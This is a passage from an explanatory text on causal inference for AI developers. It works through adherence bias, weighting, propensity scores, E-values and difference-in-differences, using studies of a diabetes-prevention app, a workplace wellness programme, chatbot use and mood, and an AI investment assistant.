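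In this example, comparing people under the same amount of stress would work just as well. Weighting becomes more useful when people decide every month whether to keep to the diet. A good diet in January might reduce someone's stress in February, and comparing only people equally stressed in February would then hide part of its benefit. Weighting avoids this because it uses February's stress only to predict who will keep to the diet from then on. The method multiplies the probabilities for each month, so someone who had an 80% chance of keeping to the diet in the first month and a 50% chance in the second, and did so both times, counts as 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 people.

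The method can't correct for anything missing from the records. If nobody had recorded stress, every person in the example would seem to have had a 50% chance of keeping to the diet. The method would then count each person as two, and the false 24-point benefit would remain.

Murray and Hernán also changed how the analysis treated missed visits. In 1980, the researchers had assumed that a man who missed a visit had taken none of his pills. But men who had missed their last visit died at 1.8 times the rate of the others, so this assumption counted some dying men as poor adherers. Murray and Hernán instead assumed that a man who missed a visit had kept taking his pills as before, and they stopped counting him once he had missed three visits in a row.

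With this change, the gap in deaths was 11.0 points before any adjustment. Adjusting for characteristics at the start reduced it to 7.0 points, and weighting for what happened later reduced it to 2.5, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 7.0.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, then compared men who took at least 80% of their pills throughout with men who never did, accounting for when each man died. The estimated gap was 0.01 points, and four other versions of the analysis put it between −0.7 and 4.5 points.

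The figure of 0.01 is imprecise. Its interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2 points, which includes the 9.4-point gap from 1980. This is partly because the method stopped counting men as soon as their adherence changed, which discarded a lot of data. Adjusting for characteristics at the start had also reduced the gap in this version from 9.6 to 1.5 points. The 2016 analysis is therefore better evidence that information from after the start makes a difference.

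### When the right answer is unknown

The reanalyses show that adjusting for adherence can work, but they were easier to check because the true effect was almost certainly zero. When Murray and Hernán used the weighting but kept the 1980 assumption about missed visits, the gap was 7.6 points (interval 2.0 to 13.1), which in a placebo group is a clear sign that something is wrong. If two analyses of a real diet gave benefits of 2.5 and 7.6 points, both would be believable, and the results alone wouldn't show which was closer to the truth. Murray and Hernán had a good reason for their choice that didn't depend on the result, but analysts won't always have one.

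They also had unusually good records. Clinic staff measured 34 of the characteristics repeatedly during the trial, including heart symptoms, other medicines and smoking. Murray and Hernán mention a Norwegian trial of bowel-cancer screening in which people who refused the examination died at a higher rate than those who had it, even after adjustment for many factors. That trial's records lacked data on smoking, among other things. A diet app may record little more than someone's weight, steps and meals.

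Murray, Claggett and colleagues (2020), in *Adherence-adjustment in placebo-controlled randomized trials*, recommend using the placebo group as a check. If good and poor adherers to the placebo still have different outcomes after adjustment, the adjustment has probably failed for the drug as well. Diet trials can't use this check because there is no placebo diet that people will follow for a year and that certainly has no effect on weight. Murray and Hernán warn that even in drug trials, the check is weaker when a placebo could affect the outcome, as it might with pain.

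### An AI coach and a human coach

A trial can avoid adherence bias by comparing everyone assigned to each group, as the Bob trial did. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, did this with 368 overweight American adults who had prediabetes, which means blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes.

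The researchers randomly referred about half of them to Sweetch, an app that came with a wireless scale and needed no human coach. It learned from people's reactions which prompts to send and when. They referred the others to a year-long remote programme led by human coaches, which began with 16 weekly sessions. Mathioudakis (2026), in *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, notes that Sweetch did not use a language model, so we can't infer from the results how well a chatbot would do.

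Participants met the target if, after 12 months, they had done at least one of the following without reaching the diabetic range:

- lost 5% of their weight
- lost 4% and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week
- lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, by at least 0.2 percentage points

In the AI group, 58 of 183 people (31.7%) met it, compared with 59 of 185 (31.9%) in the human-led group.

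Two similar percentages don't prove that two programmes are equally good, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Mathioudakis and colleagues therefore ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Their margin was 15 percentage points. The difference was −0.2 points with a standard error of about 4.85, so the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval was

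−0.2 − 1.645 × 4.85 = −8.2 points.

This is above −15, so the app passed. It could still be a few points worse than human coaching, or a few points better.

A margin of 15 points is generous when only 31.9% of the human-led group met the target, because an app that was 15 points worse would help about half as many people reach it. Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* that they expected 30–40% to succeed but calculated the size of the trial as if 50% would, because that rate requires the most participants.

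The margin matters more because the trial had no untreated group. Suppose 22% of these people would have met the target without any programme, so that human coaching adds about 10 points. An app with no effect would then be only 10 points worse than coaching, and would count as non-inferior in a large enough trial. Given the actual lower limit of −8.2, the app is unlikely to be useless if coaching adds much more than 8 points, but the trial can't show how much coaching adds.

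### Whether either programme beats no programme

The evidence that both programmes help comes from earlier trials. In the best known, the original Diabetes Prevention Program, intensive lifestyle coaching reduced new cases of diabetes by 58% over three years compared with a placebo, according to 2002 results recounted in the Timmerman Report. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) attributes this figure to people who complete a programme, but it comes from comparing everyone in each group, including those who didn't complete it. Abusamaan and colleagues also cite a review of 16 studies in which such programmes reduced new cases by 41% compared with usual care.

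This shows that the app beats doing nothing only if human coaching still works about as well as it did in those trials. That is plausible, but the recent programmes were remote, ran during the pandemic and lost about half the people referred to them. The recent trial also measured weight, exercise and blood sugar over one year, not who went on to develop diabetes.

*Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a trial that gives some direct evidence for automated advice. The trial tested Alive-PD, a programme that used computer algorithms to set weekly goals for diet and exercise. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 0.26 percentage points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care. The fall with usual care was nearly enough to meet the 0.2-point target in the Sweetch trial. Some of the people who met that target would probably have done so without any programme, partly through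 regression to the mean.

People in comparison groups can lose weight too. *Reach and Weight Loss Among Comparison Group Participants* reports on a trial in which 599 adults got either a digital programme with human coaching or a small-group class. The programme group lost 12.2 pounds on average and the class group lost 4.8, so a before-and-after comparison of the programme group alone would have overstated the programme's advantage over the class by about two-thirds.

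Several other things could have changed people's weight in both groups of the Sweetch trial. Illness and some drugs can cause weight loss. Participants weren't supposed to take metformin or GLP-1 drugs, which lower blood sugar or weight, but their doctors could prescribe them during the trial. To check for this, the researchers planned to repeat the analysis, counting everyone who took such drugs as a failure. Both groups could use other health apps, and both wore an activity monitor for a week every month and came in to be weighed. Knowing you'll be weighed can change what you eat. Randomisation should roughly balance these influences between the groups, but some of the 32% who succeeded in each group may have done so because of them.

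The app's users also had a scale at home, which may have helped more than the AI did. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) found that half of surveyed users thought the scale had helped them reach their goals, while 29% thought the AI's prompts had. The trial compared complete programmes, as *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* points out, so it can't separate the AI's effect from the scale's.

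Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, found that this was the only randomised trial among 11 studies of AI programmes for preventing diabetes. They also report its results for weight alone, with 16.9% of the AI group losing at least 5% of their weight, compared with 20.0% of the human-led group. That difference could easily be chance.

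The app had a clearer advantage in getting people to take part. In the AI group, 93.4% started their programme and 63.9% completed it, compared with 82.7% and 50.3% in the human-led group. Many people had to wait several weeks for a class with a coach, while the app and scale arrived within 8–12 days. Comparing only the people who started would be misleading, because more people in the human-led group never started, and those who did may have been keener on average than the app's users. Mathioudakis told Consultant360 that many earlier studies had inflated their results by reporting only on people who completed a programme.

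### What a developer can learn from a diet log

Lalani and colleagues later examined the app's records for 151 people in the AI group. The odds of meeting the target were 2.59 times as high for people who opened the app on more than 175 days as for those who opened it on fewer than 50. If 25% of the light users had met the target, about 46% of the heavy users would have.

Lalani and colleagues warn against concluding from this that using the app helps. The people who used it more may have been more motivated, and they were also older and weighed less at the start. Losing weight may also have led people to use the app more, because opening it is more pleasant when their weight is falling. The Coronary Drug Project found a large gap between good and poor adherers to a pill that did nothing, so a similar gap here is weak evidence that the app works.

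People who do badly also tend to stop logging. Ekwunife and colleagues describe a study of 3,933 users of Lark, another AI coaching app, in which 414 provided a weight after 12 months. Those 414 had lost an average of 4.1% of their weight. If everyone else's weight had stayed the same, the average loss among all users would have been 0.4%.

The developer can still use the log to see when people give up and which kinds of users find a plan hardest to follow. It could also ask users regularly about illness, stress and new medicines, including users who have stopped dieting, which would provide data for inverse probability weighting. It could also look for differences that the diet can't have caused. If the people who kept to the diet were already losing more weight than those who quit in the month before they all started, the two groups were different from the beginning.

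A developer could know exactly how much each diet helps the people who keep to it and still recommend the wrong one. Suppose 1,000 people are offered a harsh diet, and the 100 who keep to it each lose 8 kg because of it. Another 1,000 are offered a milder diet, and the 600 who keep to it each lose 3 kg because of it. If the people who give up lose nothing, everyone offered the harsh diet loses an average of 0.8 kg, and everyone offered the milder one loses an average of 1.8 kg. A developer who looked only at the people who kept to each diet would choose the harsh one. Offering the two diets at random and weighing everyone a year later would show that the milder one does more good.

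## Workplace wellness, chatbot use and the limits of observational records

A developer who can't assign diets at random might hope to get the same answer from an observational study as from a randomised trial. The study would use detailed records to compare users who chose to take the advice with users who didn't. A good way to test this is to run a trial, analyse the same people's records as if there had been no trial, and see whether the two answers agree. Jones, Molitor and Reif did this in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* with a health programme for university employees.

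### One programme analysed two ways

In the summer of 2016, 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois joined the study by filling in a survey about their health and work. The researchers randomly chose 3,300 of them to invite to a wellness programme called iThrive. Participants first had a health screening and filled in an online questionnaire about their habits, then got a score card with suggestions for improvement. They could then take classes in subjects such as weight management or tai chi. They had paid time off for all this, and most could earn between $50 and $350 in the first year. The other 1,534 employees could not join the programme.

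Of the people invited, 56.0% completed both the screening and the questionnaire, and the researchers counted them as participants. Only 27.4% went on to complete an activity that autumn.

The participants were already different before the programme started. In the previous year, their medical care had cost $115 a month less than that of people who declined the invitation. The average for everyone invited was $479 a month. Participants were also 8.9 percentage points more likely to have run in a local race, and they went to the campus gym more often. But they were more likely to have had some medical care and had taken slightly more sick leave, so they weren't simply the healthiest employees. The programme seems to have attracted people with moderate medical costs and put off those with very high costs or none.

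In the randomised comparison, Jones and colleagues found no significant effect on 40 of 42 outcomes after a year. The two exceptions were that invited employees were more likely to say they had ever had a health screening and to believe that management cared about health and safety. After 30 months, the researchers still found no effect on medical spending, productivity or exercise.

The researchers then ignored the employees who hadn't been invited and compared participants with non-participants, the only comparison most employers could make. They also adjusted both analyses for differences between people. Software chose what to adjust for from a long list that included age, pay, the survey answers and the previous year's value of each outcome.

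| First-year outcome | Trial | Trial, adjusted | Participants and non-participants | Participants and non-participants, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | +$18 | +$52 | −$137 | −$104 |
| Ran in a local race | +0.3 points | −1.1 points | +5.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Left the job | −2.2 points | −2.3 points | −8.0 points | −6.3 points |

All four columns estimate the effect on people who took part. The trial figures were calculated by dividing by take-up, as in the Bob trial, and none is distinguishable from zero. An employer who saw only the last column would conclude that the programme saved about $1,250 a year per participant, more than four times its cost of $271, and that it persuaded people to run and to stay in their jobs.

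Adjustment reduced the confounding but didn't eliminate it. It removed more than half of the apparent effect on running but only about a quarter of the apparent effect on spending. The records couldn't show, for example, who was planning to leave the university, and those people had little reason to start a year of wellness classes.

The spending figures are noisier than the others. The adjusted estimates differ by $156, but the standard error of that difference is about $86, so chance alone could explain it. The 3.5-point gap for running is nearly three times its standard error, which makes it much harder to explain by chance.

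The apparent savings also resemble what earlier observational studies of wellness programmes had found. Jones and colleagues collected 112 earlier estimates of the effect on medical spending or absence from work, and their trial's 95% intervals excluded 94 of them. Selection bias is probably not the only reason for the disagreement, because the intervals also excluded 21 of the 22 estimates that came from randomised trials. Jones and colleagues estimate that studies without a significant result were about a third as likely to be published, which would have made the published trials look too favourable as well. A separate trial by Song and Baicker, which randomised whole worksites, found no effect on medical spending after 18 months.

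### How adjustment works

The simplest method is matching. For each person who took the advice, the analyst finds someone of the same age, job and previous salary who didn't, and compares their outcomes. Exact matches get harder to find as the analyst adds characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give over a million combinations, so many people will have no match even in a large set of records.

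A propensity score avoids this problem by reducing all the characteristics to one number, the probability that someone with those characteristics would take the advice. In the invented pay example, 700 of the 1,000 people in a strong position asked the assistant, so their score is 0.7, and the score for people in a weak position is 0.3. Among people with the same score, those who asked have, on average, the same mix of recorded characteristics as those who didn't. The analyst can therefore match people on the score alone, or use it for the kind of weighting that Murray and Hernán applied to the placebo pills.

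Analysts can also build a model that predicts the result from someone's characteristics. A doubly robust estimate combines such a model with propensity scores and is correct if either is correct. Suppose the prediction model in the pay example ignores people's positions and predicts that everyone who gets advice has a 50% chance of a raise, the average among those who asked. The right figure for all 2,000 people is 42%.

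To correct the prediction, the analyst checks how far it missed for the people who did ask, and divides each miss by that person's propensity score. The 700 strong askers did 12 points better than predicted and the 300 weak ones did 28 points worse, so the correction is

(700 × 0.12 ÷ 0.7 − 300 × 0.28 ÷ 0.3) ÷ 2,000 = −0.08.

Subtracting 8 points from 50% gives the correct 42%. The same procedure raises the prediction without advice from 32% to 40%, and the difference between 42% and 40% is the true effect of 2 points. If the prediction model had been right instead, its errors would have averaged zero within each position, and wrong propensity scores wouldn't have mattered.

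Like weighting, all these methods fail if nobody recorded people's positions, and the doubly robust estimate would then be the original 18 points. The methods all assume that

E[Y(0) | asked, X] = E[Y(0) | did not ask, X],

where X stands for the recorded characteristics. In words, people with the same records would have done equally well on average without the advice, whether or not they asked for it. The analyst can't check this from the records, because it involves a counterfactual. (The methods also need some people of each kind who asked and some who didn't. If everyone in a strong position asks, there is nobody to compare them with.)

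### Imitating a trial

Some errors in observational studies come from timing. Suppose a developer compares people who used its job-search advice for three months with people who never used it. Anyone who found work in the second week will have stopped using the advice, so the three-month users are mostly people who are still unemployed. The advice will look harmful even if it helped many people find work quickly.

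Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such mistakes. The analyst first writes down the trial they would run if they could, including who could join, which courses of action it would compare, when follow-up would start and what it would measure. They then follow that plan as closely as the records allow. In the job-search example, they would count people as users from the day they first opened the advice, including those who stopped a week later.

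*The risk associated with ultra-processed food intake on depressive symptoms* gives an example of such a plan. The imaginary trial would assign people over 70 to eat either a lot of ultra-processed food or only a little. In the records, the researchers set the dividing line at four servings a day. They also repeated the analysis without people who had depressive symptoms or took antidepressants at the start, since depression may change what people eat.

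An emulated trial has no random assignment, so the analyst has to use one of the methods above in its place. A plan that gets every date right can still give the wrong answer if an important confounder is missing.

### Looking for missing confounders

As with the diet log, one check is to look for differences that the advice can't have caused. An outcome used this way is called a negative control. In the Illinois records, medical bills from the year before iThrive existed can serve as one. Participants were already spending $115 a month less than non-participants that year, so most of the unadjusted $137 "saving" predated the program.

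An analyst who has adjusted for last year's spending can no longer use it as a check and needs another measure that the programme couldn't plausibly change, such as injuries in road accidents caused by other drivers. Passing the check doesn't prove that the comparison is fair, because a confounder such as a planned change of job could affect whether someone gets a raise without affecting their chance of being hit by a car.

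A sensitivity analysis approaches the problem from the other side, by calculating how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result. One popular version is the E-value. For an outcome that is RR times as likely among people who did something as among people who didn't, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A survey about AI and depression makes a useful example. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, questioned 20,847 people in spring 2025, of whom 10.3% used AI at least once a day. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, education and income, the daily users' odds of being at least moderately depressed were 1.29 times as high as other people's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Since 25.9% of the other people were at least moderately depressed, this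 corresponds to a risk about 1.2 times as high. The E-value is therefore

1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2) = 1.69.

A missing confounder can't explain the whole association between daily use and depression if it is less than 1.69 times as common among daily users as among others and multiplies the risk of depression by less than 1.69.

Whether that is reassuring depends on what might be missing. Perlis and colleagues mention earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which they couldn't adjust for. Suppose that 31% of daily users and 20% of other people have been depressed before, and that this makes them four times as likely to be depressed now. Even if AI has no effect on anyone, the daily users' risk will be

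(0.69 + 0.31 × 4) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 4) = 1.93 ÷ 1.60 = 1.21

times as high, which is the whole association. Those percentages are invented but not far-fetched, so the survey is weak evidence that AI makes people depressed. The E-value also doesn't deal with the possibility that depressed people turn to AI more often, which Perlis and colleagues say would fit their results equally well.

### Five thousand facts about each Facebook user

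An AI developer might reply that its records are far better than a university's. Facebook's are too, and in *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether those records could replace a randomised experiment. They took 663 advertising experiments in which Facebook had kept a random group of users from seeing a campaign's adverts, and tried to reproduce each result without that group by comparing users who saw the adverts with users who could have seen them but didn't. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user.

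In the median experiment, adverts raised purchases and similar final steps by 5%. Propensity score matching gave a median of 64%, and a more sophisticated doubly robust method, with machine learning for both of its models, gave 24%. For early steps such as viewing a web page, the experiments gave 29%, matching gave 173% and the doubly robust method gave 83%.

The errors are so large partly because Facebook tries to show adverts to people who are likely to respond. People also have to be online to see an advert, and those who are online more can buy more online. Two of the researchers worked part-time for Facebook to get access to the data, and the third was an employee who owned shares in the company. These ties give little reason to doubt the result, because the methods the researchers criticise made Facebook's adverts look much more effective than they were.

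Chat logs have an advantage over advertising records because people often explain why they are asking. Someone who wants a raise may mention a rival job offer or a manager who has just resigned. But the developer has no such explanations from people who didn't ask, so the logs are little help in comparing them with people who did.

Conversation logs are more promising for comparing two kinds of advice. An assistant can only respond to the information it has, so a developer that keeps the whole conversation, along with anything the assistant remembered from earlier ones, has a record of everything about the user that could have influenced the advice. But it is hard to adjust for pages of free text without losing the detail that matters. People who write nearly the same thing also tend to get nearly the same advice, which leaves few useful comparisons. And the logs still can't establish the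 effect of following the advice, because whether people follow it depends on many things they never type.

### Three studies of chatbot use and mood

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, who ran the depression survey, later used target trial emulation on a similar question in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). They started with 19,099 American adults, 15.0% of whom used AI several times a week or more. They scored depressive symptoms from 0 to 27 and measured how the scores changed between surveys in 2024 and early 2025. The frequent users' change was 0.18 points lower than that of the others, with an interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

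This is better evidence than the survey because it compares how people changed instead of how they already differed. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as saying that confounding may have produced the earlier associations. But only 3,109 people, or 16.3%, came back for the follow-up. If frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to stop answering surveys, the study would have missed the harm. It would also have missed any harm that AI had done to frequent users before the first survey.

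*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-week study in which heavier chatbot users did worse. It was a randomized trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to have a short conversation with a chatbot every day. They assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. In the updated report, none of these assignments significantly affected outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

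Everyone in this trial talked to a chatbot, so the randomised part compares ways of using one and can't show what happens to people who use none. The result for heavier use is observational, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to comparing use with no use, in an experiment where ChatGPT users gave up AI for either two weeks or one day. The two-week break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations but had no significant effect on emotional state or on a broader measure of well-being.

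| Study | What it compared | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues | Frequent and less frequent AI use | Participants | No significant difference in depressive symptoms |
| Fang and colleagues, assigned use | Types of chatbot and conversation | Chance | No significant differences |
| Fang and colleagues, amount of use | Longer and shorter use | Participants | Longer use went with worse outcomes |
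| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | Chance | Less loneliness, no significant change in emotional state |

These results can all be true. Someone can become a little less lonely by asking a colleague instead of ChatGPT for help, without becoming less depressed. The emulated trial would also probably have missed an effect on depression as small as the effect Zhao and colleagues found on loneliness. An effect of that size, a tenth of a standard deviation, is about 0.7 points on the depression scale, and the trial's margin of error was nearly 0.8 points either way.

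Zhao and colleagues also found that the time people had been spending on AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell when they stopped. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. If long hours with a chatbot were making people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The daily-use result therefore suggests, though far from conclusively, that heavy use is partly a sign of loneliness that already existed. That may help explain why heavy users did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

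The experiment may have missed the people who depend on AI most, because the researchers screened 7,900 people and accepted only those who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the results to allow for this difference and got similar estimates. But reweighting works only if the people who left resemble those with similar records who stayed, so a randomised trial with many dropouts needs an assumption like those of observational studies.

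Choice can also affect how much people benefit from an assistant. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly gave them one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. A developer that surveyed only its voluntary users would find that the AI's support was better, and no adjustment would turn that result into an estimate for everyone else.

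### When records are the better choice

Some questions are still hard to answer without observational records. Suppose a certain kind of advice leads to a serious crisis for one user in 10,000, compared with one in 100,000 among similar people who don't get it. A trial that gave the advice to 1,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case. The records of 10 million users who got the advice would contain about 1,000 cases. A developer that suspected the harm also couldn't ethically give people the advice just to test it.

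Confounding is also less of a worry here, because the risk is ten times as high. The E-value is 10 + √(10 × 9), or about 19.5, and few missing confounders could be strong enough to explain such a difference. Most of the effects in the earlier trials were small changes in common outcomes, such as finding a job or feeling better, and even a modest confounder can fully account for changes that small. The developer would still need to find the crises, and people in serious trouble may stop using the assistant.

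Records are also much cheaper than trials, and they cover people who would never join one. Only 39% of the employees whom Jones and colleagues contacted joined the Illinois study, and those who did had lower medical costs than those who didn't. Records can go back years, too. A trial started today would take ten years to measure the ten-year effects of career advice, and by then nobody would be using the same assistant.

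A developer can combine records with randomisation. Jones and colleagues used insurance claims, payroll files, gym entry cards and published race results to follow the people in their randomised trial. These outcomes didn't depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm, and the researchers could follow most people for 30 months without asking them anything.

A developer that runs randomised tests can use them to check how far it can trust its records. For each test, it can set aside the randomised comparison group, estimate the effect from records alone, and compare that estimate with the randomised result, as Gordon and colleagues did with Facebook's adverts. If the estimates are usually close for questions about study habits, for example, the developer has some reason to rely on records for similar questions that it can't test. If they are usually five times too high, as they were for purchases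 on Facebook, it should not treat an encouraging result from its records as evidence that the advice works.

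## Investing and pay before and after people start using AI

Some traits missing from records like those in the Illinois wellness study, such as how careful someone is with money, hardly change from year to year. Researchers can often remove the influence of these traits by comparing each person with their own past.

### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose some employees start using an AI assistant and others don't.

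| | Average pay before | Average pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI | $60,000 | $63,600 | +6% |
| Didn't use AI | $50,000 | $52,500 | +5% |

After they started using the AI assistant, adopters earned 21% more than non-users, but they had already earned 20% more before. Adopters' pay rose 6%, while non-users' pay rose 5%. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second increase from the first, which gives an estimated effect of 1 percentage point.

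The estimate is right if the adopters' pay would also have risen by 5% without AI. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. The two groups can start at different levels, but without AI their pay would have to change by the same amount:

average change in Y(0) among adopters = average change in Y(0) among non-adopters.

As before, Y(0) is the result without AI. Nobody can observe the left-hand side, and any difference between the two sides shifts the estimate by the same amount. If the adopters' pay would have risen by 5.8% anyway, AI added only 0.2 percentage points.

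The assumption can also hold for percentages but not for dollars. The adopters' pay rose by $3,600 and the others' by $2,500, so AI added $1,100 if both groups would otherwise have had the same dollar raise. But if the adopters would otherwise have had the same 5% raise as the others, their pay would have risen by $3,000 without AI, and AI added only $600.

Researchers usually check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate in earlier years. This makes the assumption more believable, but it can't detect a change that happens just as people start using AI. Suppose one adopter in ten took up the assistant while preparing to move to a job that paid 10% more, and would have moved anyway. Those moves would add 1 percentage point to the adopters' average rise, which is the whole estimated effect. The same error occurs when investors who have already decided to rebalance their savings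 ask an assistant how to do it.

In 1978, the economist Orley Ashenfelter reported that the earnings of Americans who joined government training programmes had tended to fall shortly before they enrolled, a pattern now called Ashenfelter's dip. Suppose someone who usually earns $30,000 has a bad year and earns $24,000, then takes a course and goes back to $30,000. If other people's earnings don't change, a difference-in-differences estimate of the course's effect will be $6,000, even if the person's earnings would have recovered without it.

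Measuring from a year earlier fixes this if the dip was temporary. But if the person's factory had closed and they would have kept earning $24,000 without the course, then the course did raise their pay, and measuring from a year earlier would hide that gain. The earnings figures alone don't show which starting year is right, so researchers have to find out why earnings fell.

### Conversations linked to trades

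Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used difference-in-differences to study an AI assistant for people who invest their own money. The assistant, based on ChatGPT and Gemini, launched in November 2024 on Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform. Baldinger could link what investors asked and what the assistant answered to what they then bought and sold. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, adds that the data contain 70,000 pairs of questions and answers and cover all the accounts that each investor had linked, going back several years. (Gupta chairs Baldinger's doctoral committee, so this is not an independent account.)

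After investors started using the assistant, the share of their new purchases going into index funds rather than individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points. An index fund holds shares in many companies, so one company's failure does little damage. According to Gupta, the increase is about 23% of the earlier average, which means the share rose from roughly 33% to 41%.

The assistant often seems to have raised the idea of buying a fund itself. Investors asked about buying one in only 3.5% of their messages, while the assistant recommended it in 18% of its answers. Baldinger points out that the result could have been different, because a sycophantic assistant might have approved of whatever people already wanted to buy, or easier research might have led them to pick more stocks.

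Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. That figure includes people who would have done the same thing anyway, as does the three-quarters of people in the British trial who said they had followed a chatbot's advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, deals with this by looking at how people revise their choices after an AI recommendation. It measures whether each person changes anything, whether the change is towards the recommendation, and how much of the recommended change they make.

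### Why different starting dates need care

Mezzi's users started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares people who have just started with people who haven't started yet. Those who start later are a better comparison than people who never use AI, because they also end up wanting an assistant. But users still choose when to start, so if someone starts because they have suddenly decided to rebalance, the rebalancing could still be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

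Comparisons can also mislead when people start using the assistant at different times. Suppose that index funds would make up 30% of each person's purchases without AI, and that the assistant raises that share by 5 percentage points in a person's first six months of use and by 12 points in the next six.

| | Previous year | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 30% | 35% | 42% |
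| Started in July | 30% | 30% | 35% |

Comparing the January group with the July group in the first half of the year gives the right answer, 5 points. But in the second half, a careless analyst might use the January group as the comparison for the July group, because the January group used AI throughout. The July group's share rose by 5 points and the January group's by 7, so the assistant would appear to reduce investment in index funds by 2 points, even though it increased that investment for everyone.

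The standard regression that economists used for many years mixes the good comparisons with the bad ones. This does little harm if the effect stays the same size over time. Newer methods compare people who have started using AI only with people who haven't started yet or who never start.

### How well the estimate holds up

Gupta reports that investors who were about to start using the assistant were not already moving towards index funds faster than others. This counts against both Ashenfelter's dip and a slow drift towards funds as explanations. The increase in index fund investing appeared in the month people started using the assistant and was still there nine months later. We would expect an immediate increase if people follow good advice quickly, but also if they open the assistant when they are ready to buy a fund.

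A change at Mezzi gives better evidence. In December 2025, the platform rewrote its assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to name specific funds and stocks, then reversed the change in January 2026. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying something rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 points under the new instructions and fell by 8 points after the reversal. Investors didn't choose when the instructions changed, so private decisions to rebalance are a much less likely explanation for the shifts in what they bought.

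However, many Americans sell losing investments for tax reasons in December or invest a bonus around the new year, so a seasonal pattern could have caused some of the rise and fall. Mezzi could have ruled this out by giving the new instructions to a random half of its users.

Baldinger discloses having worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and having no financial interest in the company. Mezzi supplied the data and would presumably benefit from evidence that its assistant improves portfolios. Another reason for caution is that people who sign up to a wealth-management platform and link their accounts may be more willing than most to take financial advice.

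### Scoring the portfolio instead of its returns

A developer might want to judge investment advice by how much money people make. Baldinger instead emphasises return loss, the expected return that people give up by diversifying poorly, given how much risk they take. The economists Calvet, Campbell and Sodini used this measure in 2007 to study Swedish households. In its simplest form it is

return loss = S × σ − μ.

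μ is the portfolio's expected return above cash, and σ is the standard deviation of its yearly returns, which measures its risk. S is the extra return a well-diversified fund is expected to earn for each point of risk.

Suppose a fund that covers the whole stock market is expected to earn 6 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so S = 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. Someone who keeps half their savings in cash and half in one company's shares can expect to earn 3 points more than cash, also with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their return loss is 0.4 × 15 − 3 = 3 points a year, because moving all their savings into the fund would double their expected gain over cash without increasing the risk.

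Baldinger estimates that using the assistant reduced return loss by an average of 0.43 percentage points, or about $430 a year on savings of $100,000. The reduction was 1.01 percentage points for investors with less diversified portfolios, who had the most to gain. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* notes that Rossi and Utkus found the same pattern with automated investment advice in 2024. Some of the larger gain could be regression to the mean, as with the most distressed couples in therapy.

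Return loss does not depend on luck. If an assistant tells someone to put all their savings into one company and the shares double, they will be delighted, and a developer who scores advice by profits will count the advice as a success. Their return loss will still be high because their portfolio is badly diversified. If someone follows sensible advice to buy an index fund and the market then crashes, they will lose money, but their return loss will be low.

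Actual returns are also far too noisy to reveal a benefit of this size. Suppose that, because of luck, an investor's return in a typical year differs by about 10 points from what a better portfolio would have earned. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, a study would need (2.80 × 10 ÷ 0.43)², or about 4,200, years of one person's returns to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Studying thousands of investors helps less than it would if their returns were independent, because many of them own the same popular stocks.

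### Good decisions with bad results

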